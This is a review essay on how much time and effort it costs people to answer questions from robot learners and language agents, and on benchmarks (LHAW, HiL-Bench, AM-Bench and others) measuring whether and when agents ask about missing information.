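| Topic | 7 documents | 7 documents and words | 22 documents |
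|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball or hockey | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Cars or motorcycles | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Company earnings | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Middle East politics | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Hurricane Mitch | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| **Estimated time for the person** | **100 s** | **up to 241 s** | **315 s** |

The last row is a rough estimate from the average times, assuming two starting documents and then five rounds with ten words each. The words help a great deal with every topic when judged by the number of documents, but when judged by time they have a large advantage only for Hurricane Mitch, where a name almost determines the category. For the other four topics, someone who skipped the words and spent about a minute longer on documents would get a slightly better classifier. The estimate may understate the benefit of the words, since people could probably judge them faster in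 a list or in context than one at a time.

*Active Learning by Labeling Features* (Druck, Settles and McCallum, 2009) compared feature queries with ordinary labelling over equal amounts of time. The program had to divide apartment advertisements and research references into fields, such as rent, contact details or author. In a feature query, it asked which field a word indicates (for example, "call" indicates contact details). People took 4 seconds to answer such a query, 2 seconds to skip one, and 0.7 seconds to label a word or symbol in a text.

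The researchers used these times to simulate ten minutes of work. Labelling texts gave an accuracy of at most 57.9% on the advertisements, compared with 74.6% for the recommended way of choosing feature queries. On the references, the figures were 83.2% and 88.1%. Simply asking about the most frequent words gave 71.6% on the advertisements, so most of the gain there didn't depend on choosing the questions cleverly. Labelling texts and answering feature queries also involved different training methods, which may explain some of the difference.

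Three people then did the work themselves for ten minutes per method, and all three got better results by labelling features. However, the program needed four to six minutes to retrain after every two minutes of labelling. Users can do something else while they wait, but they have to return to the questions each time. Druck and colleagues also tried a screen that grouped related words for browsing. It helped the two users who worked on the references and slightly hurt the one who worked on the advertisements. The researchers didn't report how many of the answers were correct.

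These results may not carry over to robot tasks, where the features are often less familiar than words. The 79% accuracy in Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues' robot study came after the researchers had shown people what changing a feature would do.

### Mental effort and the order of questions

Time is a poor guide to effort, as the ratings for words and documents show. In *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021) more directly compared the effort of four types of teaching, which they called showing, categorizing, sorting and evaluating. In a user study with two tasks, they found that evaluating placed the highest load on people's working memory and was the least usable, while categorizing and showing were the least demanding.

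This makes demonstrations look better than the timings do, because people may not have to think very hard about them even though they take a long time. Merker and colleagues likewise found no clear evidence that preference queries take less mental effort than demonstrations.

Koppol and colleagues' study didn't treat feature queries as a separate type, so we don't know where they fall in this ranking. The other evidence is mixed. Comparing every feature frustrated people in the mushroom experiment, but a single question about the main feature helped the drivers in Basu and colleagues' study. One well-chosen feature query may well take less effort than a questionnaire about every feature.

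The order of the questions can matter too. Racca, Oulasvirta and Kyrki (2019), in *Teacher-Aware Active Robot Learning*, argue that a learner that always asks about whatever it is most uncertain about can make the teacher's job difficult, and that teachers then slow down or make more errors. A robot that asks about the laptop, then the mug's angle, then the laptop again makes the teacher keep switching subjects. Racca and colleagues designed a strategy that takes the flow of questions into account to keep the workload low, and compared it with the uncertainty-based strategy and a hybrid of the two. After a study in which 26 people answered questions from a small humanoid robot, they concluded that the hybrid was a good compromise between how well the robot learned and how much work the teacher had to do.

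Value-of-information calculations usually treat the reliability of an answer as fixed, but it may fall if the questions jump between subjects or there are too many of them. A question with a slightly lower calculated value can therefore be the better choice if it continues the current subject. Robots can also make accurate answers more likely by adding context, such as their best guess and how certain they are of it.

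Some designers have started to predict how much effort a question takes instead of assuming it is constant. Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024) worked on a robot that feeds people who can't feed themselves. When it has to pick up a food that is new to it, the robot can try on its own or ask the person for help. A model predicts the workload of each question from its type and the timing of the questions, and the robot weighs this prediction when deciding whether to ask. The researchers trained the model on data from an online study that included 14 people with mobility limitations. Including them matters because a question that is trivial for a healthy student may be tiring for someone who depends on the robot at every meal.

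### When the robot should speak

*Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010) compared the effects of a robot asking questions all the time, under certain conditions or only when invited. The 24 participants taught the robot, Simon, concepts made of two paper shapes. A "house", for example, has a pink triangle on top and a square of any colour below. Participants laid out two shapes and told Simon whether they formed an example of the concept.

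There were six features, namely the colour, shape and size of each piece, and three of them mattered for each concept. Simon could have asked whether the colour of the bottom piece mattered, but the researchers had it request examples instead: "Can you replace the bottom piece with a large pink circle?" The teacher was free to ignore the request. Everyone taught the robot in four modes:

- In the silent mode, Simon never asked.
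- In the constant mode, it asked after every example the teacher labelled.
- In the conditional mode, it asked after an example that taught it nothing new, or once more than 80% of all possible examples would teach it nothing.
- In the invited mode, it asked only when the teacher said, "Simon, do you have any questions?"

Only 6 of the 24 participants taught the robot the exact concept in the silent mode. The robot learned significantly better in all three modes with questions. The timing of the questions had no significant effect on what it learned, but it did affect how people felt about teaching. Some liked the constant questions because they didn't have to think, while others felt bombarded. When participants had to choose between the conditional and the invited mode, two thirds preferred the invited mode. However, some people who used the invited mode forgot to ask for questions, which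 made it close to the silent mode.

Two features of the study's design weaken the comparison with the silent mode. All participants used that mode first, so they had more practice by the time the robot began to ask questions. The study also paired each mode with the same concept for every participant, and some participants found certain concepts more intuitive than others.

Participants answered the largest share of Simon's questions in the constant mode, although Cakmak and colleagues had expected them to answer a larger share if the robot asked less often. One reason is that Simon could request a change to only one of the two pieces at a time, so it sometimes had to ask for a useless example before it could get to a useful one. This happened more often in the conditional and invited modes. Some teachers tested Simon on the example it had requested and found that it could already answer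 correctly.

People ignored mostly useless requests in the conditional mode, but they turned down a larger share of the useful requests in the constant mode. Cakmak and colleagues suggest that teachers who are in charge from the start may also be reluctant to hand over control later, especially if a question doesn't fit their plan. A teacher working on the mug's angle might similarly resist a robot's question about whether the fork matters.

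Selective questions had a clearer benefit in a fetching task. Brown University's *Robot uses social feedback to fetch objects intelligently* (2017) describes a test in which people asked for objects from three versions of a robot. One never asked questions, one always asked, and one asked only when it was uncertain. The selective version was significantly faster and more accurate than the other two. The difference from the shape experiment makes sense, because a robot that already knows which object to fetch gains nothing by asking, whereas Simon could use many of the answers to improve its concept.

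In both of these studies, the participant's only job was to teach or instruct the robot, but in practice people have other things to do. Kessler Faulkner, Gutierrez and colleagues (2019), in *Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping*, measured how much other work people completed while a robot learned from their feedback. People completed 77.5% more work with a new version of the learning method than with the earlier one, and the robot performed no worse despite receiving 48.5% less feedback.

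Someone who completes ten items of work with the earlier method would complete almost 18 with the new one. Measuring only the robot's performance would have missed this large effect on the teacher. The feedback didn't consist of answers to feature queries, so the figure shouldn't be used directly in calculations about them. But if feature queries replaced a good part of the demonstrations or feedback a robot needs, users would notice the difference in how much other work they got done.

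### What a question tells the teacher

Questions also give the teacher an idea of what the robot knows, which can offset some of the time and effort that answering takes. Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz described this as a natural advantage of learners that ask, because their questions show where they are uncertain. In the later experiment with the paper shapes, people judged Simon's progress more accurately when it asked questions. In the silent mode, they overestimated what it had learned and risked stopping too early. With questions, they underestimated it and carried on after Simon had finished learning, so the questions didn't significantly shorten the sessions.

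Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, studied how a robot's preference queries affect people's impressions of what it has learned. In their main example, a robot has learned where to stack dishes but doesn't know how high to carry them. To get a clear answer about height, it might ask a person to choose between a low movement that stacks the dishes correctly and a high one that puts them in the wrong place. The person will reasonably conclude that the robot is confused about stacking as well.

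Their model assumes that people expect a question to resemble what the robot has learned:

P(question | what the robot knows) ∝ exp(−(distance between them)²)

The question is described by the average of each feature across the movements shown and by how much each feature varies between them. The same two measures describe what the robot knows, with the variation representing its uncertainty.

Suppose the robot correctly estimates the ideal stacking error as 0, with no uncertainty, and its estimate for height is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3. It shows one movement with an error of 0 at height 0.2 and another with an error of 1 at height 0.8. The mean and standard deviation of the two heights match the robot's estimate. The stacking errors have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, when both should be 0. The squared distance is therefore 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and exp(−0.5) is about 0.61.

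A robot that was unsure about stacking, with an average and a standard deviation of 0.5, would match the question exactly and score 1. A person who starts at 50:50 between the two possibilities would be 62% sure after this question that the robot is confused about stacking. After three such questions they would be 82% sure, even though the robot knew the answer all along. If both movements had stacked the dishes correctly, the person would have become less sure that the robot was confused.

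Habibian and colleagues therefore let the robot choose the question with the highest value of

information gain + λ·(person's belief in what the robot really knows)

where λ sets the importance of keeping the person informed. With λ at 0, the robot cares only about its own learning. With a very high λ, it might show two movements that both stack the dishes and both vary in height but have the same average height. That makes its uncertainty obvious, but the answer teaches it nothing.

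Two studies with ten people each compared the combined rule with pure information gain. In the first, participants found the combined rule's questions easier to answer and more revealing, but rated the final behaviour about the same under both rules. In the second, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. After 12 of the combined rule's questions, participants recognised that the robot had learned the other two preferences but not this one, whereas after 12 questions chosen for information gain alone, they were unsure about all three.

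Participants in the second study could also stop teaching a dish-stacking robot as soon as they thought it was ready. The robot typically needed two to four questions. With the combined rule, people stopped after about six. Information gain alone chose questions efficiently, but people never felt confident enough to stop, so they answered all 12, typically at least eight more than the robot needed.

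A feature query names its subject, so someone who hears "Does the distance to the laptop matter?" doesn't have to work it out from two moving arms. But the person can't tell from the question what the robot has already learned about the mug's angle or the height, or whether it will act sensibly on the answer. Habibian and colleagues tested only preference queries, so it is an open question whether feature queries help people stop at the right time. A robot could also announce what it has learned and ask the teacher to confirm it.

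### A cost account for designers

The table lists the main costs of a question and the kind of evidence available for each.

| Cost | Evidence for feature queries | Evidence only for other questions or feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Time | About 17 seconds for a robot's question and answer; 3 to 4 seconds for a word on a screen | |
| Mental effort | Rankings and ratings of ease, with mixed results | Load of different ways of teaching; effect of question order |
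| Wrong answers | People missed 35% of the relevant words and 21% of the relevant features in a robot study | |
| Interruption | | 77.5% more of people's own work done when the robot received about half the feedback |
| Ignored questions | | Requests for examples, which people often ignored when they were useless |
| Questions after learning is complete | | 12 preference queries where two to four were enough |

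A designer can combine these factors by expressing them all in seconds. In the earlier laptop example, the detour meant a loss of 2, and an answer that was right 90% of the time was worth 1.02 per trip. Suppose the detour takes 10 seconds longer than the direct path. A loss of 1 then corresponds to 5 seconds, and the answer is worth about 5 seconds per trip. If the question takes 16.7 seconds, the answer makes up for that time after four trips. An answer that is right only 79% of the time, which was worth 0.60 per trip, takes six trips.

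If the teacher is busy and needs another 30 seconds to get back to work after the interruption, the question takes 46.7 seconds in total and makes up for that time only after ten trips, or 16 with the less reliable teacher. The interruption accounts for almost two thirds of the total, but the 30 seconds are a guess because the interruption studies didn't use feature queries. Measuring how long teachers take to get back to work would improve the calculation more than timing the questions more precisely.

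Ignored questions matter less in this example. If the teacher ignores one question in four, the robot still spends 9.6 seconds asking each one. Not counting the interruption, asking still saves more time than it takes after four trips on average. The greater danger is that people who are asked useless questions will learn to ignore useful ones, as some of Simon's teachers may have done.

Grouping the questions helps more. Three feature queries in one interruption take about 80 seconds, or 27 per answer instead of 47, so after six trips each answer has made up for the time it took. The robot would have to hold its questions until the teacher is free, which is safe only if it can take the detour in the meantime. It should also keep the group small. Druck and colleagues timed ten minutes of work, and Koppol and colleagues note that people get tired and give noisy answers, so the tenth question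 in a row may well take longer than the first and be less useful.

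## Tests of language agents: whether they ask, and when

A question is worth a person's time only if the system needs the answer and asks early enough to use it. Researchers have tested this mainly on language agents, which can be run through thousands of trials without a robot or a human teacher. These agents don't learn reward weights, so the results mainly concern whether agents notice missing information and when they ask about it.

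### Removing a detail from a task

A typical test starts with a task the agent can already do. The researchers remove a detail, give the agent a tool for asking questions, let a simulated user answer, and compare the agent's success with and without the tool.

The hard part is choosing a detail that the agent really needs. In LHAW, Pu and colleagues have a language model split each instruction into separate pieces of information and give each piece two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. One score is for how critical the piece is to success, and the other is for how easily an agent could guess it. Together they give a priority for removal:

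priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

These scores are only predictions, so agents then attempt each shortened task several times, and the results determine its class.

| Class | What happens in the trials |
|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | Every attempt fails |
| Divergent | Some attempts succeed, and the attempts end differently |
| Benign | The agent reliably infers the detail and succeeds |
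| New task | The agent reliably completes a different but valid task |

Pu and colleagues discard the new tasks. For example, if "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" becomes "Find me all users", an agent that finds all users has made no mistake, although it fails the original check. Of 233 shortened tasks from TheAgentCompany, a simulated software company, 18 were new tasks. Without the trials, a test could have counted correct work on those 18 as failure.

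The final collection has 285 shortened tasks from TheAgentCompany, MCP-Atlas (short tasks with software tools) and SWE-Bench Pro (repairs to real code). A language model that knows the removed details simulates the user. It answers questions about those details and otherwise tells the agent to use its best judgment.

The table gives the share of tasks that an agent solved in at least one of three attempts.

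| Tasks and model | Full instructions | Detail missing | Detail missing, agent may ask | Attempts with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| MCP-Atlas, Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% | 81% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% | 11% |

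Asking recovered much of the loss on MCP-Atlas, but frequent questions weren't always efficient. GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its MCP-Atlas attempts, although 20 of the 100 shortened tasks were benign, and gained about as much from asking as Claude Opus 4.5, which asked less often. On the coding tasks, GPT-5.2 gained 22 points by asking, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely asked and gained nothing.

Pu and colleagues also varied the information Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about the user's time. Each row of the table shows partial progress on the tasks over 300 attempts.

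| What the agent was told | Questions | Gain in progress (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The user is very busy | 124 | 16.7 |
| Nothing about the user's time | 186 | 23.3 |
| The user is working but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| The user is waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 |

The first 62 questions beyond the 124 that agents asked the busy user added another 6.6 points, but the next 80 added only 2.3. So agents can adjust how often they ask, and they tend to drop the less useful questions. Whether the extra 80 are worth asking depends on how much they burden the user, which Pu and colleagues didn't measure.

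### Picking the right question

An agent that decides to ask can still ask the wrong question. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests only the choice of question, using logic, planning and arithmetic problems that each lack one fact. The model gets a list of possible questions and has to pick one whose answer would make the problem solvable.

A problem is underspecified if the known facts and rules don't determine the quantity to be found. Suppose an agent has to work out the price of a trip, which is the fare plus the number of nights times the nightly rate. It knows the fare and the number of nights, so it only needs to ask for the nightly rate. The agent can find the right question by working backwards from the price to the facts it depends on, until it reaches a fact it doesn't know.

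The best models of the time scored over 80% on the arithmetic problems but only 40–50% on logic and planning. That is still far better than guessing, since the planning problems had an average of 46 questions to choose from. Models often picked the wrong question even for problems they could solve when no information was missing. In the planning problems, they also tended not to answer "not sure" when they had that option.

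The models tested included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the scores are out of date. The design is still useful because each problem has a provably right question and the score doesn't depend on a simulated user. But preferences rarely follow from a fixed set of rules, and the model doesn't have to come up with the question itself.

### Gaps that appear during the work

In many real tasks, the instruction looks complete until the work begins. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) recreates this problem in 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. Each task has three to five "blockers", which are missing, ambiguous or contradictory pieces of information. In one task, an agent has to count "quick pit stops", but the database doesn't define how short a quick stop is.

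Human reviewers checked that each blocker was realistic and had a single correct resolution that the agent couldn't guess or look up. Reference models had to pass no more than 5% of the time without asking, and at least one had to pass close to 90% of the time when given every answer. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the blockers in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% from the written task alone. An agent that asks all its questions before starting would therefore miss most of the blockers.

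A language model compares each question with the list of blockers. It returns the exact answer if the question targets one of them, and otherwise returns "irrelevant question". The score, Ask-F1, combines two measures:

precision = relevant questions / all questions

recall = blockers resolved / all blockers

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 penalises both needless and missed questions. Suppose an agent resolves four of five blockers but asks 50 questions, of which only four are relevant. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

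| Tasks and model | Solved with full information | Solved when the agent may ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databases, Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Databases, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Databases, GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Software, Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |
| Software, GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |

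GPT-5.4 asked too few questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro found many blockers in the database tasks but wasted nearly two thirds of its questions. The large drops in success occur partly because an agent needs every answer, so even a moderate weakness in asking can greatly reduce its success rate. If an agent finds each of four blockers 61% of the time, independently, it finds all four in 14% of attempts. Given three attempts, it has a 36% chance of finding all four at least once, which is close to the 39.3% that Claude Opus 4.6 achieved.

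Models released since then do much better. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the online ranking for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with a score of 80%.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 80% |

The scores appear to be the share of all tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. Some older models score higher here than in the paper (Claude Opus 4.6 had 24% there), so only comparisons within the ranking are reliable. Even so, the gap that Trinh and colleagues reported in April has narrowed a lot. We can't tell from a higher success rate whether a model asks better questions or just more of them.

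### Gaps that agents don't notice

In both LHAW and HiL-Bench, an agent that ignores a gap usually fails at the task. A missing restriction is harder to notice, because the agent can finish the work without it. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AM-Bench* with 48 tasks, each in seven versions. One version is complete, and in each of the other six a goal, some context or a constraint is either missing or ambiguous. They ran every version three times with each pairing of five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and four harnesses (the software that supplies a model with tools and context), for a total of 20,160 runs.

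The agents could ask questions, but nobody replied. To estimate how much replies would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete task.

| Version of the task | Finished the work | Respected the constraints | Both | Both, if someone had answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | |
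| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

When a constraint was missing, agents finished the work as often as before but almost always violated that constraint. Answers would have raised success by only 3.2 points. Since agents succeed on about 76.5% of fully specified tasks, they probably asked in only about 4% of these runs. This case most resembles a neglected feature, where a robot with no reason to suspect that the laptop matters can deliver the coffee and treat the task as complete.

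How often agents asked depended more on the harness than on the model. Agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of the runs with incomplete tasks, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. A test of one model in one harness may therefore reflect the harness more than the model.

Estimating the value of an answer this way avoids the quirks of a simulated user, but it assumes the agent asks every question at the start and receives all the missing information, so it will overstate the benefit of late or poorly chosen questions.

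Even recent models often ask about the wrong things. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on tasks in a web browser. A language model played 44 different users, rewriting each task in that user's words and answering the agents' questions. Average task completion fell from 0.689 with the original instructions to 0.441 with the rewritten ones. The agents asked 609 questions over 3,330 runs, and only 24% of those questions were about a requirement the user had left out.

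Forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask a question wasn't enough to recover the loss. In 59.9% of the cases that lost points, the agent acted on the user's request but got a requirement wrong, which a question about omissions can't fix. In another 11.2%, the user had asked the agent to stop, for instance before sending an offer, and the automatic check counted the unfinished task as a failure. A test that scores only completion can therefore penalise an agent for stopping when it should.

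### Supplying the missing detail at different times

None of these tests separates when an answer arrives from how well the agent asks for it. Gulati and colleagues separated the two by disabling the question tool and sending the missing detail themselves, in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format."

They expected the best time to depend on how much work relies on the missing detail. They express this as a limit on the value of information:

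value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

The commitment, C(t), is the share of the agent's actions up to time t that depended on the missing detail. Suppose that detail is the goal, and knowing it from the start raises the chance of success from 0.40 to 0.80, so its value is 0.40. If half of the agent's actions so far depended on the goal, learning it now can raise the chance of success by at most 0.20, because the agent has already committed itself through those actions.

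Gulati and colleagues predicted that details about the goal and context would lose value quickly with delay, because nearly every later action depends on them. They expected details about inputs, such as which file to use, to lose value gradually, because only some steps need them and the agent may find the file itself. They expected details about constraints to lose value too, because the agent may have to redo work that broke a rule it didn't know about.

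The inequality is better understood as a rough description than as a law. Agents can often undo an action, for example by rewriting a file. Also, if every action depends on the goal, C(t) is 1 from the first action, so the goal detail should be worthless immediately, but it wasn't. Gulati and colleagues didn't measure C(t), so their experiment tests the predicted patterns, not the inequality itself.

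The experiment used 84 shortened tasks from LHAW (36 from MCP-Atlas, 30 from TheAgentCompany and 18 from SWE-Bench Pro). Each model attempted every task three times under each of seven conditions. In one, the instructions were complete. In another, a detail was missing and never supplied. In the other five, the missing detail arrived 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through the task. Four models attempted the MCP-Atlas tasks and three attempted each of the other two sets, making 6,048 runs in all.

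The percentages refer to the average number of actions the same model needed with full instructions. If it needed 20, the message for the 30% condition arrived at action 6. The table gives success rates on MCP-Atlas and the share of the gap that the detail closed:

share recovered = (success − success without the detail) / (success with full instructions − success without the detail)

| When the detail arrives | Goal: success | Goal: share recovered | Input: success | Input: share recovered |
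|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0.80 | 100% | 0.57 | 100% |
| 10% | 0.78 | 95% | 0.46 | 54% |
| 30% | 0.50 | 25% | 0.36 | 13% |
| 50% | 0.44 | 10% | 0.36 | 13% |
| 70% | 0.39 | −3% | 0.32 | −4% |
| 90% | 0.39 | −3% | 0.25 | −33% |
| Never | 0.40 | 0% | 0.33 | 0% |

The goal results fit the prediction. An early message restored almost all of the lost success, but most of the benefit was gone by 30% of the way through the task. Input details recovered about half of the gap at 10%, but only an eighth at 30% and 50%. They also lost most of their value early, so the results only weakly support the abstract's claim that input details, unlike goal details, keep their value through roughly half of the task.

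These rates come from small samples. The goal results cover 18 combinations of a model and a task, so 0.78, 0.50 and 0.39 correspond to 14, 9 and 7 successes. The input results cover 28 combinations, of which 13 succeeded at 10%, 10 at 30%, 10 at 50% and 9 at 70%. The combinations also aren't independent, since several models attempted the same tasks. The early drop for goals is large enough to take seriously, but the later differences of one or two successes could easily be chance.

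MCP-Atlas provides no useful evidence about constraints, because agents succeeded only 12% of the time whether or not the instructions included the constraint. The context results come from only five combinations.

### Late answers on the coding tasks

The SWE-Bench Pro results contradict the abstract's further claim that receiving any type of detail after the midpoint is worse than never receiving it.

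| Missing detail | Combinations | Never | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 21 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Constraint | 31 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Input | 24 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Context | 12 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.67 |

A constraint supplied at 90% still recovered about half of the gap, while an input detail recovered 60% and a goal detail 68%. In the context row, agents did worse with full instructions than without the detail, which shows how noisy the results for small groups are.

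Late details may help more here because an agent can edit code it has already written. The design may also make late details look more useful than they are. Some repairs took a single action with full instructions, and for those tasks all five messages arrived at action 1. An agent with incomplete instructions may also work for longer, so 90% of the usual length may come well before it finishes. Any message could also prompt an agent to check its work again. Sending some agents a message with no new information would have tested this, but none of the seven conditions included one.

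On TheAgentCompany, agents rarely succeeded even with full instructions (20% of the time for goals, 29% for inputs and never for constraints), so timing could make little difference. All goal results with a message were between 0.08 and 0.12, compared with 0.12 without one.

Late details lead to wasted work even when the agent recovers. Gulati and colleagues counted the actions that agents took before the message but not in the runs with full instructions. On TheAgentCompany, the share of such actions rose from 0% when the message came at 10% to 21.7% when it came at 90%. On MCP-Atlas it rose from 38.4% to 52.9%, and on SWE-Bench Pro the average number rose from 0.7 to 10.4. These figures are upper limits on wasted work, since an agent may learn something useful while searching a database for the right table.

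The researchers argue that timing effects depend mainly on the task rather than the model, because success rates across tasks were strongly correlated between models on TheAgentCompany (0.78 to 0.87). But two models' success rates will also correlate if the same tasks are hard for both, regardless of when the message arrives.

### When the models asked by themselves

Gulati and colleagues then restored the question tool and let three models work on seven tasks from TheAgentCompany, for 100 sessions each.

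| Model | Sessions with a question | Average time of the first question | Sessions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the way through | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | | |

The prompt included a warning that critical information might be missing and an instruction to use the tool to ask for it. Gemini 3 Flash therefore failed to follow a direct instruction in all 100 sessions, and the other two models might have asked even less often without that prompting.

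The paper concludes that no model asked at the best time. This is plausible for goals, but the evidence for an early deadline comes from MCP-Atlas. On TheAgentCompany, where these sessions took place, supplying the goal early didn't measurably help. The comparison also doesn't show why Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded more often than GPT-5.2 while asking later and less often. Claude may have asked better questions, or it may be better at these tasks.

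An agent can usually check the goal in its first few actions, but the HiL-Bench results show that it can find many other gaps only after it starts working. Telling agents to ask every question 10% of the way through a task would push them to guess what might be missing. A fair measure of delay starts when the agent could first have noticed the gap.

### Measuring good timing

A timing score needs to cover whether the agent asked, how late it asked, how much work it wasted, and whether the answer was useful enough to justify asking.

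Suppose 40 out of 100 tasks need a question. An agent asks in 50 tasks, 30 of which need a question. Its precision is 30/50, or 60%, and its recall is 30/40, or 75%. It interrupts the user needlessly in 20 tasks and fails to ask in 10 tasks that need a question.

This calculation depends on the 60 complete tasks. Every HiL-Bench task has at least three blockers, so the test can penalise irrelevant questions but can't measure how often an agent interrupts when nothing is missing. For this reason, *CLEAT* (2026) separately reports how often an agent asks about vague instructions and how often it makes the right decision across both vague and complete ones. With the mix of tasks above, an agent that always asks would score 100% on the first measure and 40% on the second.

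Delay is the number of actions between the first sign of the gap and the question. If a database reveals two possible customer tables at action 4 and the agent asks which one to use at action 12, the delay is eight actions. If the agent then discards the work from five of those actions, the wasted work is five actions. Delay can exceed wasted work because some of the agent's work may be useful whatever the answer is.

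The last measure is the outcome minus a penalty for asking. Suppose the agent earns 10 points for each solved task, loses 1 for each question, and solves 80% of the tasks that have no missing details. When a detail is missing, it solves 70% of the tasks if it gets an answer early, 40% if it gets one late and 30% if it gets none.

| Agent | Precision | Recall | Questions | Tasks solved | Net score |
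|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | | 0% | 0 | 60 | 600 |
| Always asks early | 40% | 100% | 100 | 76 | 660 |
| Asks selectively, early | 60% | 75% | 50 | 72 | 670 |
| Asks selectively, late | 60% | 75% | 50 | 63 | 580 |

The two selective agents have the same precision and recall, but the late one does worse than an agent that never asks. The early one barely beats an agent that always asks, and its lead grows if the penalty per question is larger. With a penalty of 2 points per question, the early selective agent has a net score of 620 and the agent that always asks has 560. A report on an agent should therefore give the net score for several penalties, especially since researchers rarely know the true one.

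### What simulated users hide

The simulated users in these tests answer immediately and correctly, and asking them carries no penalty. Real users may be away, misunderstand the question, or not have made up their minds.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models a person who oversees several agents and is only sometimes available. The model has separate penalties for notifying the person, the person's answer, each search the agent makes and each period of delay. If the person is available in 20% of periods, a question from a single agent waits five periods on average, counting the one in which the answer arrives. An agent that asks at action 2 of a 20-action task could be a third of the way through before it gets a reply. On MCP-Atlas, a goal detail had lost most of its value by that point.

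The agent can limit this loss by doing work that doesn't depend on the answer. Wang and colleagues show that an agent with such work can do better by asking sooner, since the person can reply while it carries on. The agent can also look for the answer in existing records, but each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. If there is a 50% chance that the records contain the answer, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it when it is there, the first search has a 25% chance of success. That chance falls to 17% after one failure and 10% after two.

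When several agents are working, a question that one could have answered itself may delay another's more urgent question. In 864 simulated cases, a policy that accounted for such delays cut total costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three common rules for when to ask. Tests with one agent and a user who replies instantly can't detect these delays.

Wang and colleagues still assume that every answer is correct. In the robot study by Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, people recognised relevant features 79% of the time. If answers were right at that rate, an agent that asked perfect questions about four independent blockers would get four correct answers only 39% of the time. The best agent under Wang and colleagues' assumption might therefore serve real users poorly, and they would benefit more from one that checks surprising answers.

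HiL-Bench also requires every gap to have one exact resolution. This makes scoring reliable, but it excludes informative answers such as "it depends".

### What a test of feature queries would need

A test of feature queries could reuse much of this design. Researchers would choose what the demonstrations show about a feature, instead of removing a sentence from an instruction. The mug task would need at least four versions.

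| Version | What the demonstrations show | What a good learner does |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher cares about the laptop but neglected it | Widely varying distances | Asks about the laptop |
| The teacher doesn't care about the laptop | The same varying distances | Asks about the laptop |
| The feature is irrelevant, such as distance to an apple | Widely varying distances | Doesn't ask |
| The teacher cares about the laptop and showed it | A consistent detour | Infers the weight without asking |

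The first two versions have to use the same demonstrations, because the learner can't tell neglect from indifference without asking. They also need a different definition of a needless question from the one in HiL-Bench, which counts a question as relevant only if it uncovers a gap. Under that definition, a feature query that gets the answer "no" would lower the agent's precision. But in the earlier example, where the laptop had a 30% chance of mattering, a perfect answer was worth 1.4 even though it would be "no" 70% of the time. The test should therefore judge a question by what the learner knew when it asked.

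The researchers could check the fourth version with trials like those in LHAW. If a learner that can't ask questions still keeps the mug away from the laptop reliably, the demonstrations already contain the information, and asking for it would be unnecessary.

The test should also score the outcome by the teacher's true reward, not just by whether the robot completes the delivery, because agents in AM-Bench finished their work while breaking rules nobody had mentioned. After the questions, the researchers should move the laptop and the person, then score the robot's new paths. Repeating this over many layouts would also measure the benefit of reusing an answer, which a test with a single task leaves out.

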